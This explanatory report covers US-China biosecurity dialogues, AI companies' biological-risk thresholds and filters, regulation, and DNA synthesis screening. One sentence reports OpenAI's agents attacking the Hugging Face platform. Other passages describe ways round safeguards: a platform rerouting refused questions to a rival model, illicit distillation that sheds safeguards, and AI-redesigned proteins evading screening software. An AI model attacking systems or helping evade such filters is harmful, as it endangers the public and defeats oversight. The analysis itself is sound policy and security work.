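The United States and China opened a nuclear security centre together outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement" on the subject, according to NTI (2026), and official talks have not resumed. Experts from both countries have continued a private dialogue that began in 2018, and they met at the centre in July 2026.

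### From an online meeting to Beijing

NTI's partner in the biosecurity dialogue is the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), which is formally non-governmental but close to China's foreign ministry. The first meeting took place online on 2 April 2024. NTI reports that more than 20 experts from universities, companies and NGOs took part and spent some of the time defining key terms. This was probably necessary, because Chinese speakers commonly use one term, *shengwu anquan*, for both biosafety (preventing accidents) and biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse).

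A second online round followed on 14–15 January 2025. According to NTI, it covered oversight of dual-use research, good practice in DNA synthesis screening, safeguards for AI in the life sciences, and the training of younger specialists.

The experts met in Beijing in November 2025. Jaime Yassif, then NTI's vice president for global biological policy, and Dai Huaicheng, CACDA's secretary-general, chaired the dialogue. NTI again says the participants came from universities, industry and NGOs but does not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any AI developer or DNA maker attended.

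### The seven requests

The meeting led to NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026). Only Yassif and Dai signed it. It asks "the international community" to:

1. make it a shared priority to stop non-state actors from misusing modern biology
2. take part in joint assessments of new biological risks, including those from AI, and work on practical solutions
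3. invest in biosecurity innovation, including technical guardrails for AI in biology
4. pursue mandatory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders and of customers
5. support experts in jointly writing standards for the oversight of dual-use research, for governments to consult
6. develop national and international frameworks against mirror life
7. keep training the next generation of biosecurity leaders through exchanges, workshops and dialogues

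The fourth request is the most specific. In January 2025 the experts discussed "best practices" in screening, and a year later the organisers asked governments to make screening compulsory. Chinese scientists signed a similar demand in London that April. But the joint statement calls for screening rules "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices", which lets each country decide which sequences to check, which customers to refuse and how to punish a seller. This probably made the statement easier for both organisations to sign.

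In their sixth request, NTI and CACDA make their firmest judgement, that mirror life should "never be created". Such organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses, and scientists fear that immune systems might not recognise them. Nobody has made one, so neither country would have to give up an existing product or programme.

The statement's first request and opening paragraph both concern non-state actors, so neither side had to discuss the other's government. The US State Department has questioned China's compliance with the Convention for years, and China voted for Russia's proposal to investigate the United States over laboratories in Ukraine. A passage on state weapons programmes would have required the organisers to address such accusations. The statement does not mention these programmes, verification or the Convention.

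It also proposes no limits on AI models, such as a capability threshold or a test before release, and does not mention open-weight models. Chinese and Western experts can agree on such limits, since the red lines that scientists signed in Beijing in 2024 restrict AI systems. Those scientists signed as individuals, whereas CACDA signed as an organisation, which may explain the greater caution.

### The Tianjin Guidelines as a precedent

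American and Chinese experts wrote the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists (2021) together, and the text reached the negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention. The guidelines grew out of a Chinese proposal, which Pakistan supported, for a code of conduct under the Convention. Tianjin University's biosafety research centre developed them with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies that endorsed them the same year.

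The guidelines contain ten principles on matters such as ethics, obeying the law, training, care in publishing results and the duties of institutions. They do not ban any experiments or list any pathogens. Universities and laboratories are supposed to adapt them into their own codes.

China wanted the Convention's members to endorse the guidelines at the 2022 review conference, but they did not. In August 2026 the Working Group was still arguing over whether to mention them. The United States was opposed, even though an American university had helped write them. One plausible reason is that China had promoted the guidelines so strongly that other governments came to see them as a Chinese project. Informal bodies such as the Global Health Security Agenda have been more receptive.

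NTI and CACDA's statement may meet the same problem if either government adopts it as its own.

### China's own rules

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, covers areas including epidemics, laboratories, biotechnology research, genetic resources and the threat of biological weapons. It classifies biotechnology research as high, medium or low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk research, and they must get approval or file a record first. Buyers of important equipment and special biological agents on a control list must register so that officials can trace the purchase. Private individuals may not buy or own them.

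These controls apply mainly to the physical stages of an attack. The law predates ChatGPT and sets no rules for AI models. It also doesn't explicitly require DNA sellers to screen their orders, so China too would have to do something new to meet the fourth request.

A national cybersecurity standards committee published China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, a year after the first version. The framework warns that training data includes basic knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that extremists or terrorists could use a model to acquire the ability to make them. It advises developers to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of the training data, as the scientists in London also recommended. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own.

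Of the two, therefore, only the framework covers AI models, and unlike the law, it is not binding. Like the joint statement, its passage on weapons is about terrorists and does not mention states.

China's government also works on biosecurity with its neighbours. In the same month as the Beijing dialogue, it hosted a workshop in Guangzhou with Malaysia on carrying out the Convention in Southeast Asia. Participants came from 11 countries, according to the *Co-chairs Summary of the Second Regional Workshop* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry's *Remarks at the Opening Ceremony of the Second Regional Workshop* (2025) welcomed guests including Meyer, chair of the Convention's Working Group.

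### The official dialogue on AI

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed the previous November. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) lists the Chinese agencies that attended, which dealt with science, economic planning, the internet, industry and foreign affairs. The Americans came from the National Security Council and the departments of State and Commerce. The list includes no health agency from either country. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

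US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng set up the current AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations and have already held its first session, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The two men negotiated for 12 hours in New York on 20 September 2026.

The leaders confirmed the plan at the end of Xi's state visit that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. The governments will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a communication channel for incidents. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while China calls it AI. Beijing said only that it respects the American wording, according to Mint's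 *US-China AI hotline?*.

Biological weapons appear only in second-hand accounts of what Bessent wants to discuss. An Anadolu Agency reporter, in a story carried in Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, paraphrased him as wanting shared protocols for several threats, including the spread of biological weapons to non-state actors. Speaking to CNBC the same day, Bessent listed the dangers as "uncontrollable agents" and "non-state actors, and cyber non-state actors", as quoted in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. He may have mentioned biology elsewhere, but he was describing a subject for future talks, and China's published text does not include it.

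The incident channel also needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to assign technical staff and agree on when to notify each other. The experts VOA interviewed gave examples of such incidents, including an AI agent breaking into websites, a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital and an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

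This design works poorly for biological attacks. An AI agent that breaks into a computer system leaves evidence in the system's records, but a deliberate outbreak would at first look like a natural one, and investigators might take months to learn that the attacker had used an AI model. A more useful early warning would come from a company that notices a user seeking help with a weapon. The governments would then have to decide whether an attempt counts as an incident and how much to reveal about the user.

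On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

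Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. AsiaOne's Reuters report, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention biology, a separate session of the AI dialogue or a working incident channel. The two leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

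### Did the experts prepare the ground?

The private talks came before the September announcement and may have influenced it, though the timing alone doesn't show that they did. In the week of the Geneva meeting, American and Chinese specialists were also discussing AI in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes them as influential people with close government ties. NTI and CACDA published their statement seven months before the announcement, and its first request matches Bessent's reported interest in non-state actors.

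The biosecurity dialogue cannot have led to the Geneva talks, however, because Biden and Xi had agreed to hold them five months before the dialogue first met. Other events also offer a more obvious explanation for the 2026 incident channel. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, prominent people had spent weeks calling for stricter rules, and Bessent discussed the attack and the channel in the same interview. The trade negotiators already had a summit to prepare. Neither government's text cites the experts or takes up their requests on screening, dual-use research or mirror life. The September agreement would very probably have been the same without the February statement.

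More plausibly, years of private talks on AI may have given officials contacts and a shared vocabulary to use once the leaders wanted an agreement. That would be hard to see from outside, and the public record neither confirms it nor rules it out. The experts' influence would be easier to see in the exchange on testing methods, because NTI and Concordia AI already have American and Chinese evaluators working on a common reporting template for biology. If the governments adopted a similar template, the private work would have had a visible effect.

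### The case for distrust

Many American officials doubt that cooperation with China on AI is safe. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said cyberattackers were using. Three days before the leaders met, his government further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Chinese officials, who had already complained in Geneva about American pressure, could take this as a sign that safety talks are a way to slow China down. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear.

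Open-weight models make the problem worse. Chinese companies release many of the strongest ones, and many laboratories outside the United States have not made the safety commitments that OpenAI and Anthropic have, as Goldsmith notes in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*. An American company's restrictions on its model's help with biology do little if users can download a foreign model without them. But American institutions publish open models too, including Evo, the genome model. Goldsmith argues that the danger is not confined to one country, so both have a reason to manage it. He would even allow the United States to share intelligence on biological risks with China.

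That would take a lot of trust, and COVID-19 destroyed much of what there was. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group said the available evidence favoured a natural origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the data the group had requested. Three months later, in the speech that proposed AI verification for the Convention, Trump blamed the pandemic on reckless experiments abroad. China has suggested that the virus may have come from the United States. If a new outbreak began in either country, its government might fear that a warning sent over the incident channel would be used as evidence against it.

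American voters seem more willing to cooperate. In a YouGov poll that NTI commissioned with ReThink Media, nearly 80% of registered voters said that working with China to reduce catastrophic nuclear, AI and bioterrorism threats serves US national security. NTI has an interest in that answer, and the question was too general to show whether voters would accept sharing intelligence or test results.

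The proposals differ in how much the two governments must trust each other. Either government could require its own DNA sellers to screen orders, which would give it some protection even if the other did nothing, though customers could still order from abroad. A channel for reporting incidents works only if each side believes the other's warnings and is willing to send its own.

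## How have AI companies and their regulators responded?

Anthropic and OpenAI treat their strongest models as possibly able to help a beginner make a known biological weapon, and both restrict what those models will do in biology. They did so because of their own test results, under rules that they wrote and can change. The European Union and California have since made part of this arrangement law, but neither limits how much biological help a model may give.

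### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers agreed only to look for risk thresholds, while 16 companies promised to set their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia. The 16 included China's Zhipu AI, whose head had signed the Beijing red lines two months earlier. More organisations had joined the pledge by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

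Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its models. According to the law firm Freshfields in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework would say at what point the company considers a risk "intolerable", and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below that point. The details were due before the Paris summit in early 2025.

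Each company decides what level of risk is intolerable, so it could set its threshold too high for any model to reach and still keep the pledge. The pledge was voluntary, with no penalty for breaking it. It changed little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both published similar frameworks in 2023. If the Seoul pledge made a difference, it was more likely at companies that had no framework.

### How a threshold works

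To set a threshold, a company defines a capability in advance. It then tests each new model for that capability. If the model has it, or the tests can't rule it out, the company must have certain safeguards in place before release.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model meets this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model meets CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if it can substitute for the rare human expertise needed to develop one.

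Anthropic sometimes adds safeguards beyond those its thresholds require, as it did with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and released it with the matching protections, including automated filters that detect and block requests for help with such weapons. It concluded that the model does not reach CB-2, but still added broader safeguards than it had used for the earlier Opus 5. These restrict some biology research that could be used for good or harm.

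Anthropic judges its smaller models partly by comparing them with larger ones. It reasoned that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, so if Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2, Sonnet 5.5 does too. For Haiku 5.5, its smallest new model, the company ran only automated biology tests, not those that use human experts and participants. This saves time, but a model that is worse overall can still be better at one task. On part of a test about predicting the properties of RNA sequences, Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and the much larger Mythos 5.1. But it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences, which is one reason the company wasn't worried.

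Anthropic switched on the stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It later explained that this was a precaution prompted by the model's improving test results. It had not shown that the model could help a novice make a weapon, and the Active Site trial, run that summer with models of the same generation, did not settle the question either. The safeguards came before firm evidence of the danger, which is the purpose of a precautionary threshold.

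OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar pair of levels. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI first applied the High level in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. OpenAI also called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

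OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold are similar enough that a model that meets one would probably meet the other. The companies' upper thresholds differ more. OpenAI's explicitly covers a system that does the work by itself, while Anthropic's depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts. A government that wanted a common threshold could start with the lower level.

### How Anthropic's thresholds have changed

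Anthropic has reworded its CB-2 threshold, which now looks harder to meet. The threshold used to cover a model that could "significantly help" threat actors with novel weapons. It now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company policies, notes in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic calls the revision a clarification.

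In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its next big release, Mythos 5, did not cross CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In the same passage of the system card (the document that reports a model's test results), reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That is very close to the old definition's wording. The old definition had other conditions too, so Mythos 5 might not have met it, but the company would have had a harder time explaining why.

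One argument for the new wording is that "significantly help" is so vague that a very good textbook might qualify. The AI blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. A model might also help a team that already has experts by making them much faster, and it is not obvious that the new test would count this.

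The policy as a whole has also become looser. According to *Section 2*, another set of notes on Anthropic's evaluations, Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, relies less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, which the company publishes in regular Risk Reports. The company also dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, under which a company would stop if it could not keep a risk below its threshold, whatever its rivals were doing.

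### Who checks the company's judgement

AI companies mostly test their own models for biological risk, though outside organisations help to build the tests. For example, SecureBio worked with the consultancy Deloitte and the research company Signature Science on long virology tasks for Anthropic's models, according to the notes in *SecureBio*. Helping to build a test does not mean that an organisation has checked the results.

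*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review posted on the forum LessWrong, examined the public evidence for one such judgement. It agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, probably falls short of CB-2, but was much more critical of how the company had reached that conclusion. Anthropic relied heavily on the opinions of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

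The reviewers also suspected that one automated test made the model look weaker than it is. In an RNA design task, people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), which cost about $50 at Fable 5.1 prices. The reviewers estimated that people had between two and ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems when they can work longer, so a low score might partly reflect a small budget.

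The reviewers' strongest complaint was that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of chemical and biological risk for this model, though it had given third parties a near-final version to examine for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own. An outside assessor with access to the unpublished data could have told the public whether the conclusion held. The reviewers said SecureBio had already done something like this for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

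OpenAI has also had SecureBio review several of its models. SecureBio tested their knowledge with questions that ranged from general biology to troubleshooting work on dangerous agents. It did not systematically test how well the safeguards would resist attempts to bypass them, and it could not say whether they would stop a highly motivated user. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. The review is more informative than a company's own assurance, but SecureBio has no power to hold back a release.

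### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic disclosed in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026 that its biology filters had not covered the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The Next Web reported that roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges during that time. A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging, so nobody could review the traffic without going back to the raw transcripts.

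Suppliers were responsible for vetting the contractors they provided, and many suppliers' checks would not have stopped even the relatively unskilled people covered by CB-1. Anthropic later used a model to search every human message from the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful were potentially dual-use. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk.

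Anthropic did, however, revise its February self-assessment, which had rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the contractor platforms. It now rates the risk at that time as low. It also admitted that finding this gap makes it more likely that others exist. The company deserves some credit for publishing this, and The Next Web observes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether other companies have had similar failures. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with some oversight of the company, can now demand an outside audit of the reports but had not done so when The Next Web's article was written.

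### Trusted access and the Frontier Model Forum

In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time, with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knew this would frustrate people with harmless questions, but building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it introduced a more precise filter, which cut these diversions by about 85% in testing. Users could now get answers from Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers could not make full use of Fable 5.

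Anthropic offers professionals trusted access to its models. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced one model under two names, Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.1, which is open only to approved users and has safeguards designed to allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. According to its *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic has also been setting up an access programme for life scientists with the US government and has enrolled the first participants.

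This is very close to what the scientists in London asked for in April 2026, and it leaves out some legitimate users, as their proposal might. For example, a vaccine researcher in a country where Anthropic does not offer its services has no legitimate way to apply.

Companies also share some information with one another, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped pay for the Active Site trial. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It has published a classification of biological safety tests, and in 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about threats, weaknesses in safeguards and worrying capabilities. This could help one company recognise a user whom another has banned. But the exchanges are private, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the information concerns biology or whether it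 has stopped anyone.

### What Anthropic found on its own platform

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries, and said it was not claiming that the researchers intended harm.

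The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such work can help vaccine developers, but this project was to take place at a military research institute. Investigators then found an unauthorised platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developer had set it up to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and Claude later helped to edit write-ups of the same research.

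In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models limited the researcher to two older, weaker ones. Anthropic estimates that these gave mainly clerical help, and much less of it than a newer model would have given.

The filters had little effect in the other three cases. One user had Opus 5 write a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters did not stop it because the research was dual-use and explicitly about weakening a virus. Another researcher built a collection of venom molecules and a system for improving them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. The third user redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress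 reports vague.

The New York Times' headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, fits the first case best and could easily have given readers a different impression of the others. In the last three, the work mostly went ahead until Anthropic banned the accounts. In at least two of those, it banned them because the users had broken its rules on where people may use Claude. A scientist in an excluded country has to hide their location to use Claude for any research, so hiding it is weak evidence of a bad purpose. The request for vague progress reports is more suspicious, although secrecy is also normal in national research programmes. The newspaper reported that Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before its release, takes a harsher view of the cases than Anthropic does.

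Anthropic does not present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. It also searched 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. The search covered only institutions that the company already distrusted, so it does not show how common such work is among Claude's users in general.

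The cases mainly show a limit of the filters, which Anthropic designed to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, the danger that CB-1 describes. All five cases involved working scientists, several with state support, and much of their research concerned new molecules or altered viruses. A filter that checks one technical question at a time cannot distinguish an expert who wants to make a medicine from one who wants to make a weapon. Anthropic concludes that it has to know who the user is and should offer its strongest biological capabilities only through trusted access. That conclusion is reasonable, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in it because it sells such access.

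The chikungunya case also shows the limits of what one company can do, because the platform could send refused questions to a competitor. Anthropic says it told other AI companies and government authorities what it had found. It also accuses seven Chinese laboratories of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice known as illicit distillation. Models trained this way do not inherit the original model's safeguards. Anthropic found in its own research that copying a model's general reasoning this way could help produce dangerous biological abilities even when few of the copied answers were about biology.

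### Where pledges have become duties

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when a model's training used more than a set amount of computation. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one accepted way to comply. Its safety chapter requires signatories to always assess the risk that a model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks easier, as well as the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

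The code builds on the approach that companies were already using. A signatory must define levels of risk in advance, measure its model against them and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators, which would address the main complaint about Mythos 5.1. The code does not set a threshold for how much help a model may give a novice. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did, must show that they meet the law's requirements another way. The European Commission has been able to enforce these requirements since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

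California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do this is by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

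The Californian law thus requires a company to follow a framework that it writes itself. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can still raise a threshold that its next model is about to reach, if it does so openly. Most biological AI models fall outside both laws because their training uses too little computing power.

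A proposed legal framework hosted by Anthropic would go further in some respects. It lists biological weapons first among the catastrophic risks that developers would have to address. A government agency would review which companies the rules cover at least once a year, though the industry would have a say in those reviews.

### Why companies act

Test results explain the timing of the main decisions better than expert statements do. Anthropic attributed its precautions for Opus 4 to the model's performance on its evaluations. In explaining the restrictions on Fable 5, it cited its own capability assessments and the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, but no expert statement. OpenAI applied its High level in the same month that the AIxBio Global Forum published its warning, but the level was already in its framework.

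Experts have had more influence by working on tests of AI models than by signing statements. SecureBio helped write the questions used to decide whether a model needs stricter safeguards, and Anthropic consulted outside specialists when it rewrote the rules for Fable 5's filter. Without that work, the companies might have noticed the danger later. Company heads signed an open letter in June 2026, but it concerned DNA synthesis, which is a different industry.

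Commercial pressure can make AI companies either more or less cautious. A company whose model had helped to cause an epidemic would face lawsuits and might go out of business, so companies have a strong reason to be careful even without a specific law. But they have a reason to loosen their filters when customers can't get answers to ordinary medical questions, and Anthropic did so within about two months. It also moved the most tempting research into a programme for approved users, which kept some protection in place.

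Legal requirements cannot explain the first safeguards because they took effect later, although the AI Act had passed in 2024 and companies knew what was coming. The effect of legislation should be clearer when a company wants to abandon a safeguard. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and reworded CB-2 while California's law was already in force. That law required companies to be open about such changes but did not prevent them. The European Commission has a stronger power, since it can challenge a company's judgment that a risk is acceptable.

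## How did DNA synthesis screening move from expert advice to government rules?

On 5 November 2026 the White House made synthesis screening a condition of federal research money. Scientists who take that money will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from sellers that screen orders with government-verified software. A federal advisory board had called for screening guidelines in 2006, and for most of the next twenty years companies screened voluntarily. The new rules don't cover people who buy DNA with private money.

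### How a seller checks an order

To order DNA, a customer sends a company a text file containing a string of the four letters that stand for DNA's building blocks, the nucleotides. A company that screens does four things:

1. Software compares the file with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It works through the order in short windows, so a dangerous stretch inside a long harmless one still shows up.
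2. The company checks who the customer is, where they work and what they want the DNA for.
3. Staff review the doubtful cases. Many matches are innocent, because dangerous microbes share ordinary genes with harmless relatives and vaccine researchers have good reasons to order pieces of a virus. The company then fills, delays or refuses the order, and may report it.
4. The company keeps a record, so that investigators can trace the order later.

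Gammack, chief executive of the American DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, explains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that companies look most closely at a customer after a match.

Much of the cost of screening comes from the doubtful cases. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told KPBS (2019) that software can do most of the screening, but a near-match takes up the time of a highly paid employee. The price of making genes keeps falling, while the cost of reviewing a near-match stays about the same. Screening therefore takes a growing share of what a seller earns, and a company that skips it can undercut its rivals.

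### Where dangerous orders can slip through

The simplest gap in screening is that some sellers don't do it. In April 2025, many American sellers were screening voluntarily, but some American companies and many foreign ones were not, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* counts about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers in China, so an American rule leaves a large part of the market uncovered.

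Someone could also divide an order among several companies, none of which would see the whole. Screening shorter stretches of DNA makes this harder but produces more false alarms, because a short stretch is more likely to appear in a harmless organism by chance. Companies could compare their orders, but they have commercial reasons to keep customers' designs secret.

Benchtop synthesizers make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no outside company sees the sequence unless the machine checks each job. Monrad, Janika and Tessa write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, funds biosecurity projects and is looking for someone to do this work.

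Screening can miss unfamiliar sequences, and AI widens this gap more than any other. A model might redesign a harmful protein so that it still does the same thing but no longer resembles anything in the database.

### The voluntary years

In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered part of the smallpox genome by mail, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The same year, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the government issue screening guidelines, according to a later report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics institute.

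Several companies acted before the US government did, forming the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreeing on a common protocol for checking sequences and customers. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* in 2010. HHS had put out a draft for 60 days of public comment and received 22 individual responses, which suggests that few people were paying attention.

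Some experts preferred voluntary rules to law. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* argued that governments should back industry guidelines because regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when technology moves quickly. That was a fair point about a young industry, and sellers learned a good deal about screening in those years. But the consortium had no power over companies that stayed outside it, and Gammack, whose own company screens, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system".

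HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) extended the health department's advice to buyers as well as sellers, but the advice was still not binding. According to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, the department's page on the subject, anyone who passes on a sequence of concern should check the recipient and keep a record, and makers of benchtop machines should build in a check that runs before the machine starts.

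In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 20688-2, a standard for making synthetic genes that includes biosecurity screening. It was one of two international efforts to give sellers in different countries a common standard. An ISO standard has no legal force by itself, but a government or a large customer can require it, and a seller can then show the same certificate in every market.

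The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva non-profit that grew out of NTI's work, addresses the cost of screening by distributing the Common Mechanism, which is free, open-source screening software. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the obstacles the software's designers had in mind: the expense of building a tool, the need to fit existing commercial practice, differences between countries, and benchtop machines. Free software removes a small company's best excuse for not screening, but the company still needs a trained person to review doubtful matches.

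### A weakness repaired before publication

In October 2025, *Science* published a Microsoft-led study of how well screening detects AI-redesigned proteins. In computer tests, some redesigned sequences got past the software that DNA sellers use. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out, but they did find a real weakness in the screening.

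The researchers treated the flaw in screening software the way computer security experts treat a software vulnerability. They privately told the people who could fix it, and screening companies wrote and released patches before the paper appeared. The patches worked well, but the updated software still missed a few of the designs.

Publishing the study was also difficult because other scientists needed the data to check its results, but the data could have shown an attacker what had worked. The team kept the most sensitive material out of the paper and gave it to IBBIS, which decides who may see it. Applicants have to explain who they are and why they want the material, and more sensitive material requires closer vetting. *Science* accepted the arrangement. As a result, IBBIS, a small non-profit, now judges which scientists are legitimate, although no government assigned it that role.

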